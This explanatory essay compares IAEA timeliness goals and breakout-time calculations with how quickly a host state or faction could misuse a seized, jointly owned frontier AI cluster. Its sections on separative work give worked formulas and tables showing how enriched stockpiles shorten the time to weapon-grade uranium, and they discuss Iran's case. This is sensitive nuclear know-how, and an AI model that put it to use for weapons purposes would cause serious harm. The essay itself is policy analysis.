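# Nuclear timeliness goals, breakout time and the speed at which a seized AI cluster could be misused

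## Two kinds of shared facility and what seizing them means

Timeliness goals are the target times within which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect that a state has abruptly taken enough nuclear material for a bomb out of peaceful use. The agency bases them on how long the state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. AI policy has a similar timing problem. Some researchers and officials have proposed that several states jointly own the very large computing facilities that train the most capable AI systems. The host government, or a group within it, could seize such a facility and shut the other owners out. The other owners' options would then depend on how quickly whoever seized the facility could put the machines to dangerous use.

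### Enrichment, centrifuges and plutonium

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. These are isotopes, forms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Only uranium-235 can by itself sustain a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split at least one more. Most power reactors and all uranium bombs therefore need a larger share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. Enrichment raises that share.

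Nearly all commercial reactor fuel contains between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235, according to the US Department of Energy. Uranium below 20 percent counts as low-enriched, and anything above that as high-enriched. The dividing line has a basis in physics. The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that a nuclear explosive becomes theoretically possible at about 20 percent, although it would need an impractically large mass of uranium. Weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent because a bomb then needs much less material.

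The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant separates them using the small difference in their mass. Operators convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges, cylinders whose rotors spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them, passing the richer gas forward to the next machine and the poorer gas back to the previous one.

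The same enrichment technology can produce reactor fuel and bomb material. By Holdren's figures, about 2,900 modern centrifuges can keep one large power reactor in fuel, or could do the enrichment for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year, depending on the design. An ordinary civilian plant is therefore worth guarding, and potentially worth seizing. How soon a seized plant could yield bomb material depends heavily on the uranium in its stores on the first day, since partly enriched uranium needs less further work.

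Plutonium offers a second route to a bomb. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over hours and days. The plutonium remains in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it. It can then be used in new fuel or in a weapon. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment.

### What the IAEA can and cannot do

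States without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons have to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. As *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes, the agreement gives the agency the right and the obligation to verify that the state's declarations about its nuclear material are correct and complete. The agency has to establish that the declared material is where the state says it is and that the state has left nothing out.

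Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of member states. The Board calls on the offending state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment supplied through the agency, and the agency can suspend a member's rights and privileges. The Statute gives the agency no power to occupy a plant or impose trade sanctions.

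The agency therefore serves to warn other countries, which are responsible for enforcement. The US Department of Energy, in *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021), describes a finding of non-compliance as a judgement that alerts those countries to a possible undeclared weapons programme. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, stresses how much enforcement depends on the preferences of the great powers.

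Iran's case shows both the use of such warnings and how slowly they work. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in the 2000s. Sanctions and then negotiations followed, and it took about ten years to reach the agreement that took effect in 2016 and gave inspectors extensive access. On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Inspectors had had no access to key Iranian sites since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto sanctions.

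### Urenco, a plant with several owners

Several states can own enrichment capacity together. The best-known case is Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and Germany created under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. According to Urenco's *Governance* page, the British and Dutch governments each hold a third of the shares, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the remaining third. A Joint Committee of the three governments oversees safeguards, security procedures, exports of the technology and changes of ownership, but has no role in daily operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that the governments, rather than the shareholders, have final responsibility for protecting the company's know-how.

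The location of the plants matters as much as the treaty. Urenco has three European plants, one in each founding country: Capenhurst in Britain, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany. A later plant in the United States is covered by a separate treaty. A founding government that seized the plant on its own soil would break the treaty and gain uranium and centrifuges, but its partners would still have their own plants. The IAEA's Statute similarly requires that nuclear material in the agency's keeping be protected against "forcible seizure" and distributed geographically to avoid large concentrations in any one country or region.

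### Chips, weights and what a cluster does with them

An AI cluster is a data centre, or a group of them, in which many accelerator chips work together on the same task. An accelerator is a processor that carries out a very large number of calculations at once. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips as its standard unit, though it notes that the H100 is already nearing the end of its life. Real clusters contain thousands of such machines. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, which is no longer near the frontier, in a data centre with 16,000 H100s.

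A cluster trains a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called the model weights, until its outputs improve. When training ends, the weights are in effect the finished product. Anyone who has them can copy the model, and can run it with suitable chips and software. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 70 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The most capable models are bigger, but they are also files that can be copied.

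Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour or sharpen a particular skill. Inference means running the model to get answers or actions. The three activities differ greatly in scale, since a frontier training run occupies much of a company's computing power for months, whereas a single answer may take seconds, but they do not need separate buildings. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) surveys this year's chips and finds some that suit only inference, but the general-purpose accelerators handle all three. A cluster that can train a model can therefore alter and run one too, much as a centrifuge hall can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb.

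The two kinds of facility differ in what they hold when seized. A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel holds no weapon-grade uranium, so a seizer has to produce some. An AI cluster may already hold the weights of a finished, dangerous model, and the seizer then only has to get past the access controls and run the model. If the weights are elsewhere, or unreadable without the other owners' consent, the seizer would need much longer.

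### A jointly owned frontier cluster

Frontier AI systems are the most capable ones of the day. Wasil describes two similar proposals for building them jointly. Ian Hogarth, chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed the "Island" plan, a joint laboratory in a highly secure facility. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory whose members share the cost of accelerators that none of them would build alone.

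Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes one version, a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth, and the leading Western technology companies. He likens it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs under American leadership. He rejects CERN as the closest model because frontier AI has military uses and because he thinks the risk of espionage rules out a joint project with China. The main motive for the partnership is to share the cost. Belfield projected that a training run around 2030 might need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, which would be an extraordinary risk for any one company.

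Belfield compares the joint cluster, which would distribute its results to partner countries, to a central enrichment plant that sends low-enriched uranium to power stations. Users in those countries could access the finished model remotely while the weights stayed at the cluster. Alternatively, licensed companies or agencies there could receive the weights, under monitoring to prevent further copying and any fine-tuning that would give the model dangerous capabilities.

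The United States would have much more control over the partnership than its allies. Belfield expects the US government to take the main decisions and allies to have a right to be consulted, but no vote. The clusters would be in the United States, and the American national security community would run their physical security, computer security and staff vetting. Allies would therefore be paying for a facility in another country, whereas each of Urenco's founders hosts a plant. Belfield considers spreading a cluster over several countries, but thinks this would be more expensive, less efficient and harder to keep secure.

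Belfield nevertheless ranks the allied project above a purely private or purely national one for resistance to misuse, though last for feasibility. He reasons that a leader would find it hard to prepare something reckless in secret if several governments and companies had to be informed and kept more or less content. That is plausible as long as the partners stay in the project. But their final sanction is to withdraw, which would leave the chips, the power supply and any weights on the site in the host's hands. The strict security he wants would also be of limited help, because it defends against outside thieves and the host would be operating it.

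No such cluster appears to exist as of October 2026. In September 2024, Belfield knew of no significant dialogue between states on the details of one. But data centres with some foreign involvement are common. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States and found that 537 involved another country's government or companies as operator, funder, supplier or owner. Those are mostly ordinary commercial or public facilities, very different from a frontier cluster that several states own and govern together.

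### The host state and the faction

Seizure here means an open takeover of the facility by its host state or by a faction, against the other owners' will. It differs from covert misuse, in which forbidden work goes on while the facility appears to operate normally.

The host state is the more obvious candidate. International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory, and its police are nearby. Richardson and colleagues warn against equating that claim with control, which also depends on enforcement power, the cooperation of the company that runs the site and existing agreements. American companies operate 48 percent of the non-American projects in their dataset, weighted by investment, which suggests that the distinction matters in practice. A government that sent soldiers into one of these sites might find that the people who know how to run it work for an American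 company. Belfield's design would remove most of that obstacle, because the host would also lead the partnership, guard the site and be home to many of the companies with the necessary skills.

A faction is a group inside the host state that acts without the rest of it, such as a leader's inner circle or the security service that guards the site. Belfield lists the use of advanced AI to concentrate power or erode democracy from within among the dangers any such project must guard against, and he calls for oversight by Congress and the courts. A faction would be in a weaker position than a whole government. Its own country's army and courts might oppose it, the power company could cut off the cluster's electricity, and the other owners might find allies in the host government. But these pressures would give it reason to hurry, and it might need only the guards and a few system administrators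 to begin misusing the cluster.

People who compare nuclear technology with AI often assume that other governments would have months to respond to a nuclear violation but only days to respond to misuse of a seized AI cluster. Both figures need checking, because many of the procedures states use in the nuclear case, from periodic inspections to Security Council debates, take weeks or longer to produce a result. If misuse takes days, the other owners need to know which safeguards would still help them.

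## What the IAEA's timeliness goals measure

The IAEA's goal of "timely detection" comes from INFCIRC/153, the 1972 model for the comprehensive safeguards agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign with the agency. Paragraph 28 gives the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons or unknown purposes, and the deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection. The document does not define "timely" or "significant", and the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no figure for how quickly inspectors should discover a breach.

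The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA, worked on how to quantify the agency's detection goals. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Thomas Cochran, 2005) reports that after several years the group decided it needed four numbers: the amount of material that matters, the time within which inspectors should detect its loss, the probability that they will detect it, and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 the group sent its estimates to the agency's director of safeguards as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

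### How much material counts

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. The 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2002) sets this at 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, so the total weight depends on the enrichment. One significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or nearly 1.9 tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent. The thresholds allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

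One significant quantity does not always correspond to one bomb. Cochran considers 375 kg of uranium enriched to about 20 percent. It contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity by the low-enriched standard. Enriching it further would produce roughly 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, enough for three significant quantities by the high-enriched standard.

Cochran also thinks the thresholds for plutonium and high-enriched uranium are far too high. He and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, earlier proposed dividing them by about eight, to 1 kg of plutonium and about 3 kg of uranium-235. If they are right, a state could take enough for a bomb without the loss reaching the agency's threshold. The agency kept its existing thresholds in the next edition of its glossary (IAEA, 2022).

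### From diverted material to weapon parts

Conversion time is the agency's estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given nuclear material into finished metal components for a weapon. It depends mostly on the material's starting form. Plutonium metal needs only casting and machining, while plutonium in spent fuel must be reprocessed first, and low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment.

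In 2001, the IAEA defined detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. The agency said it should correspond approximately to the conversion time. The timeliness goals set target detection times for three broad categories of material, and inspectors use these targets to decide how often to visit. Direct-use material can go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. Its goal is one month, or three months if it is in irradiated fuel, which is hard to handle because it is radioactive. The goal for indirect-use material, such as low-enriched uranium, is one year.

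| Material at the time of diversion | Conversion time | Timeliness goal in the 2001 glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of plutonium or high-enriched uranium, unirradiated mixtures and scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

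In estimating conversion times, the agency assumes that the state already has every workshop it needs, has tested its processes by making dummy components from substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The conversion times exclude this preparation, which might take years. They also exclude transporting the diverted material to the workshop, assembling the weapon and anything that happens afterwards, such as fitting it to a missile.

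Conversion time differs from breakout time, which runs from the decision to break the rules until the state has enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. Conversion time continues until the bomb's metal parts are finished and, for low-enriched uranium, includes the enrichment.

Cochran checked the shortest estimate, 7 to 10 days, against the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Los Alamos had assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts before the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge finished producing the uranium, much as the IAEA assumes a modern state would. Cochran estimates that Oak Ridge did not have enough uranium for the bomb before 14 July 1945, and the metal took about two days to reach Los Alamos. The last components left by air on 26 July, so Los Alamos must have made them in nine days or less. This suggests that the estimate is realistic for a prepared state today. One wartime case cannot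 prove this, but that bomb needed more uranium and more components than the design the IAEA assumes.

The timeliness goals cover only abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity within a short period. A state might instead take small amounts over many months. The agency calls this protracted diversion and looks for it by comparing a plant's measured stocks with its records. This comparison can miss diverted material at a large reprocessing plant, where Cochran puts the normal discrepancy at 0.5 to 1 percent of the material passing through. In a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, that would be between half and one significant quantity of plutonium annually. He calculates that at a commercial plant ten times as large, a state could take a significant quantity in about a month without the agency detecting it. More frequent inspections would help little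 unless the measurements also improved.

### Where "months" is right

Nuclear violations leave other governments months to respond only in the cases in the lower two rows of the table. These include an ordinary enrichment plant making reactor fuel, the kind that Urenco's partners share. A state that already stores separated plutonium or high-enriched uranium would need days or weeks to make the metal parts for a weapon. If a state enriches its uranium to a higher level, or separates plutonium from its spent fuel, the time it needs falls from months to weeks before it has diverted anything.

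Cochran doubts even some of the longer figures. For spent fuel, the time needed depends heavily on whether the state already has a reprocessing plant. He cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, which estimated that a crude, hastily built plant could start work four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal, about two bombs' worth, roughly a week after that. Sandia Laboratories estimated that the preparation would take about eight months with a staff of six technicians. A state that already runs a declared reprocessing plant can skip that preparation, so Cochran would give it the one to three weeks that apply to separated plutonium.

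Cochran makes a similar argument about low-enriched uranium. Centrifuge plants are small and use little power, and a state with a declared plant can hide purchases of parts for a secret one among its legitimate purchases. It could also take over the declared plant openly and rearrange it to make weapon-grade uranium. In either case, he thinks conversion could take weeks to months, depending on the size of the plant and the technology, so the agency's upper limit of a year is too long. His estimate assumes that the hidden plant already exists or that the declared one is intact. A state without either would have to build one, and for that state many months remains a reasonable estimate.

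### Too long to match, too short for diplomacy

Cochran's main objection is to the goal for plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal, in the top row of the table. If detection time should correspond to conversion time, that goal ought to be 7 to 10 days, yet the agency set it at one month. A state that removed the metal the day after an inspection could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the inspectors were due back. If it took pure compounds instead, it could finish between about nine days and three weeks before they returned. The goals for irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium equal the longest conversion time in their range, so meeting them gives warning only if the state works slowly.

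Cochran would therefore set every goal at the lower end of the conversion range. That would remove the mismatch, but even one month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from completing a weapon. He thinks a month is too short for the agency's staff to prepare a report for the Board of Governors and for the Board to refer the case to the Security Council. Weekly inspections would give other governments a little more notice, but still not enough for procedures that take months.

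Cochran concludes that the answer is to bar states without nuclear weapons from keeping a significant quantity of separated plutonium or high-enriched uranium, and from operating enrichment or reprocessing plants of any size. He would also rule out some of the related research. This is a large demand, because non-nuclear states already run such plants for civilian purposes and the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. But one can accept his argument about timing without accepting the ban, since it shows only that inspection cannot give months of warning when the work takes days.

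### Planning targets that deter

The goals can be defended as guidelines for planning inspections, which is how the advisory group presented them. INFCIRC/153 also makes deterrence part of the objective of safeguards. On this view, inspectors do not have to detect a diversion in time for the Security Council to act. It is enough that a state considering diversion expects to be found out early and decides the risk is not worth taking.

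Inspections every three months could plausibly deter a state that is not fully prepared. The IAEA's conversion times assume that hidden workshops are ready and the bomb's other parts have passed their tests. A state that still had to build a reprocessing plant would need months, during which an inspection would probably reveal that fuel was missing. Even a state that meets these assumptions would first have to prepare in secret, and intelligence agencies or inspectors might notice. A state could also be punished if the missing fuel was discovered after it had built its first bomb, and its government might fear that.

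But the defence is weakest for the most dangerous material. A prepared state with plutonium metal could finish making weapon components before the monthly inspection, so it would risk being punished afterwards but not being stopped. Whether that risk deters it depends on how other governments would respond, which the frequency of inspections does not determine. Inspectors may also miss a diversion when they do arrive. In planning its accounting checks, the IAEA used a detection probability of 90 percent where it wanted a high one and 20 percent where it accepted a low one. Cochran adds that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals called for.

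Deterrence through detection also depends on the violator wanting secrecy. In 2001 the IAEA wrote that safeguards should deter more strongly the better the agency is at detection "and the more the State wishes to proceed undetected". It dropped the quoted words in 2022, but the point still applies. A host state that openly seizes a shared plant has accepted that its partners will know. It would have to refuse inspectors access, which the agency lists as a sign of possible diversion, so the warning would come on the first day. The one-month goal would then be irrelevant. The partners would need to know the conversion time of the material inside the plant and how long they would take to respond.

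### From fixed goals to state-level approaches

The goals in the table never applied uniformly. The IAEA allowed longer ones for a state where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity. That conclusion required the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Several of the conversion assumptions are less plausible in such a state, because the agency has looked for hidden workshops and found none.

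This exception grew into a different method. The agency developed its standard inspection rules, the Safeguards Criteria, between 1988 and 1995. They set the frequency of checks by the type of facility and the quantity and type of material, and assumed that any state might be able to make weapon parts. In the early 1990s the agency learned that some states with comprehensive agreements had undeclared material and activities elsewhere, which scheduled inspections of declared stocks would not have revealed. It began reforms in 1993 and adopted the model additional protocol in 1997. From the early 2000s it wrote separate inspection plans for individual states, first for those that had received the favourable conclusion and later for others.

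As the IAEA describes the current method, analysts first work out the plausible routes by which a state could obtain one significant quantity in metal form. For example, it could divert spent fuel from a declared store, reprocess it secretly in a declared plant and convert the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. The analysts consider what the state is technically able to do, without trying to guess its intentions. They then set objectives for detecting each step, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period. They also consider six factors, including the state's technical abilities, its cooperation and the agency's experience there.

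The meaning of detection time changed along with the method. In 2001 it was the maximum delay the agency would accept. By 2022 it had become an estimate of the time available to detect a step on a particular route. The newer definition comes closer to what other governments need to know, because it depends on how fast the state in question could move. Its drawback is that the resulting plan is an internal IAEA document, so outsiders cannot examine whether its target is short enough, the way Cochran did with the public one-month goal.

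The chapter on safeguards concepts in the 2022 glossary no longer defines the timeliness goal. It keeps conversion time, with the same estimates as in 2001, and the "timeliness component" of an inspection goal, which concerns the regular checks needed to conclude that no abrupt diversion occurred during the year. But the IAEA still uses the goal in practice. In a letter to Iran on 30 July 2025, which the IAEA (2025) later summarised for its Board, the agency called one month its "timeliness goal" for detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of high-enriched uranium, and told Iran that verification was overdue.

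### Iran's unverified uranium

The letter concerned a stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which the agency estimated at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. AFP reported in TRT World's *UN watchdog urges Iran to permit verification of enriched uranium stocks* that Iran was the only country without nuclear weapons to enrich uranium to that level. The stock contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is consistent with the estimate of up to ten bombs by the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi. Uranium at this level counts as direct-use material, so the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks. If the stock is still uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, it counts as a pure compound, with a conversion time of one to three weeks. That time excludes any further enrichment to weapon grade, which estimates of Iran's breakout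 time cover.

Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities far more often than its timeliness goal required. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, describes the inspections as nearly daily. The agency stopped its verification work when Israel began its attacks on 13 June, before Iran decided to restrict inspections. According to the IAEA (2025), it had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. On 2 July, Iran's president reportedly signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

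Grossi and Iran's foreign minister tried to restore access by signing an agreement on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025, but Iran declared it void on 20 November, according to the agency report reproduced in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Inspectors had still visited every facility unaffected by the June 2025 attacks at least once by February 2026, except for a power plant under construction, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). They later returned to the Bushehr reactor, but none of these visits covered the 60 percent uranium.

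When the agency reported on 13 November 2026, it had not verified the stock for 17 months, about 25 times the longest conversion time for a pure compound. The Business Times reported that the agency also did not know where a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium was. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched material, but they did not show what the vehicles carried.

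This does not mean that Iran has made weapon parts, since the conversion estimate assumes working facilities and the attacks damaged several of Iran's. In October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). That is some reassurance about the known sites, but less about an enrichment plant at Isfahan whose exact location the agency does not know, as The Insider reported from the same November document.

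The agency knew at once that it had lost sight of the uranium. It wrote to remind Iran of the one-month goal 47 days after the attacks began, and its Board reported Iran to the Security Council almost 15 months after the attacks. This was the first such report in 20 years, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). In November 2026 Grossi told member states that the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared nuclear material.

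## How nuclear breakout time is calculated, and why it can fall to days

Breakout time is how long a state needs to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. Unlike conversion time, it doesn't include making that material into metal parts. A deliverable weapon takes longer than either, because the state must also build the explosives around the metal, assemble the device and make it small and sturdy enough for a missile or aircraft.

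Usage of "breakout" varies a little. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, uses the term only when a state openly makes bomb material as fast as it can. Voûte and Lincy (2021), in *Beyond the IR-1*, measure breakout as the time needed to produce enough material for a small arsenal, and call production at secret sites "sneakout".

### Separative work

To estimate breakout time for a uranium plant, analysts divide the enrichment work that remains by the work the plant can do in a year. They measure both in separative work units, which express the effort of splitting one stream of uranium into a richer stream and a poorer one. Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium as feed and turns it into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste. If x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream, then

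separative work = P × V(x of product) + W × V(x of waste) − F × V(x of feed)

where V is the value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The value function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope, so nearly pure uranium-238 has as high a value as nearly pure uranium-235. Glaser explains that the function takes this form so that a centrifuge's rating does not depend on the enrichment of the uranium passing through it. Analysts can therefore use one capacity figure for a centrifuge at every stage from natural uranium to weapon-grade.

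A plant rated at 5,360 units a year would need about a year to enrich natural uranium to 90 percent and produce one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235. At that enrichment, 25 kg of uranium-235 is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium. If the natural uranium is at 0.711 percent and the waste is discarded at 0.3 percent, conservation of mass gives about 6,062 kg of feed and 6,035 kg of waste. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass and subtracting the feed term gives 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 units. A Los Alamos National Laboratory rule of thumb gives a similar figure of roughly 5,000 units a year to get from natural uranium to 90 percent.

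The same plant is much faster if it has enriched uranium in store:

| Uranium at the start | Uranium-235 left in the waste | Uranium needed | Separative work units | Time at 5,360 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711 percent) | 0.3 percent | 6,062 kg | 5,360 | One year |
| 5 percent | 0.711 percent | 578 kg | 1,197 | About 12 weeks |
| 20 percent | 0.711 percent | 129 kg | 433 | About four weeks |
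| 60 percent | 20 percent | 49 kg | 62 | About four days |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early because it consists largely of removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 5 percent enrichment there are 19, and at 60 percent fewer than one. By the time a plant has enriched uranium to 5 percent, the level used in reactor fuel, it has done 78 percent of the work of enriching it to 90 percent for a bomb. Cutting breakout time from a year to four days by adding centrifuges alone would take about 86 times as many. The stock of enriched uranium on the site therefore affects breakout time at least as much as the number of centrifuges.

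A large stock also saves time by letting the operators leave more uranium-235 in the waste. The four-day figure assumes that they discard uranium still enriched to 20 percent. If they stripped the waste down to the natural level, they would need only 42 kg of the 60 percent uranium, but the work would take nearly eight days. Cochran's figures for 4 percent reactor fuel show the same trade-off. Making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium from 622 kg of this fuel takes 1,769 units of work. Starting with 1,144 kg and leaving much more uranium-235 in the waste takes 894 units, about half as much.

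The formula describes an ideal cascade, where a cascade is a set of centrifuges that pass gas to one another. Glaser simulated a more realistic plant with an early type of centrifuge and compared two ways of reaching weapon grade: passing the product through the existing cascades again, or re-piping the cascades so that one feeds the next. With natural uranium, repeated passes discard so much enriched material that the plant makes less than half as much bomb material as it would after re-piping. With uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent, repeated passes do slightly better than re-piping. About 2,000 machines, rated at 5,000 units a year in total, could use repeated passes to turn this enriched uranium into one significant quantity in about three months. That is close to the 12 weeks in the table, so the ideal figure is a fair guide for a plant of this size.

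### How the 2015 deal kept Iran a year away

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent. It also limited Iran's capacity to enrich more by restricting the number and type of centrifuges. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the aim was a breakout time of at least one year, for at least ten years, if Iran used its declared plants.

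The cap of 300 kg of gas allowed Iran to hold about 203 kg of uranium, including about 7.4 kg of uranium-235. That is less than a third of a significant quantity, so no number of centrifuges could have produced enough material for a bomb from the stockpile alone. Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. By the formula above, a full stockpile would have saved it about 940 of the 5,360 units of work.

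For the remaining 4,400 or so units to take a year, Iran's capacity could not be much above 4,400 units a year. Voûte and Lincy put the real output of the IR-1, Iran's oldest and most common centrifuge, at about 0.8 units a year. At that rate, a one-year breakout time allows about 5,500 IR-1s. It would allow only about 440 of the newer IR-6s, if Iran's claim that each produces 10 units a year is right. Limiting the number of centrifuges would therefore have achieved little without also restricting which models Iran could use. The deal let Iran test the advanced models but not use them to build up a stock of enriched uranium.

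The deal depended on both limits. After the United States withdrew in May 2018, Iran broke both, and the IAEA found it exceeding them from July 2019. In 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 percent with advanced centrifuges. In March 2022 a State Department official said Iran could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in as little as one week. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that this would take "probably less than one week".

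State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that going back to the 2015 limits would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but not to the full year, because Iran had learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges. Its engineers would have kept that experience even if Iran had given up its enriched uranium stock and dismantled centrifuges.

At least one estimate covered only Fordow, a plant Iran built in secret inside a mountain near Qom. Iran stopped enriching there under the deal, but began preparing to restart in November 2019 and later used IR-6s there to make 60 percent uranium. Richard Nephew, a former American deputy envoy for Iran, wrote in the Washington Institute's *The United States May Destroy the Fordow Enrichment Plant* that Fordow could probably make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in five to six days. The article appeared in June 2025, during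 the Israeli attacks but before the American strike on the site. If Fordow started with 60 percent uranium and discarded waste at 20 percent, his estimate implies a capacity of about 3,800 to 4,500 units a year. That is less than the capacity of the plant in the table, which would have needed a year starting from natural uranium.

### Why nobody can do the same sum now

Calculating breakout time requires knowing the amount and enrichment of the uranium a state can access, and how many working centrifuges it has. Outsiders have not known either for Iran since the strikes of June 2025.

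In March 2026 Grossi said a little over 200 kg of the 60 percent uranium was underground at Isfahan, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026). He was less specific about the rest, some of which may have been destroyed or damaged at Natanz and Fordow. Iran had told the agency it was taking "special measures" to protect its material. American intelligence reportedly believed Iran could reach the Isfahan store through a small opening, and that the United States and Israel would notice an attempt to move the uranium. Iran's foreign minister said the same month that the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it.

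The number of centrifuges Iran has is just as uncertain. The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021, and until June 2025 Iran could make more than it had installed at Natanz and Fordow. Some may be at Iran's third enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reported that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know whether that plant held any nuclear material. Iranian and American officials said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

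These gaps leave a very wide range of possible breakout times. A surviving plant with a tenth of the capacity in the table would need about six weeks if Iran could feed it uranium enriched to 60 percent. It would need more than two years with 5 percent uranium and ten years with natural uranium. If Iran had no working plant, it would first have to build one. Any single estimate of Iran's breakout time therefore depends on a guess about whether it has a working plant, how much capacity the plant has and what uranium Iran can feed it.

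American intelligence agencies still estimate a longer period, the time Iran would need to produce the uranium and build the bomb. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, a Straits Times article citing anonymous sources, reports that before June 2025 the agencies put this period at three to six months, and afterwards at nine months to a year. The estimate had not changed after two months of the war that began in February 2026. The range presumably rests on judgements about hidden stocks and machines that outsiders cannot check.

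### Taking over a declared plant

Even while the deal was working, the one-year standard counted only declared plants, although the US government had judged that Iran was more likely to make bomb material in secret ones. A State Department official described breakout time to the Congressional Research Service as a "useful metric" for setting negotiating goals, which is a more modest claim than saying it predicts how Iran would get a bomb.

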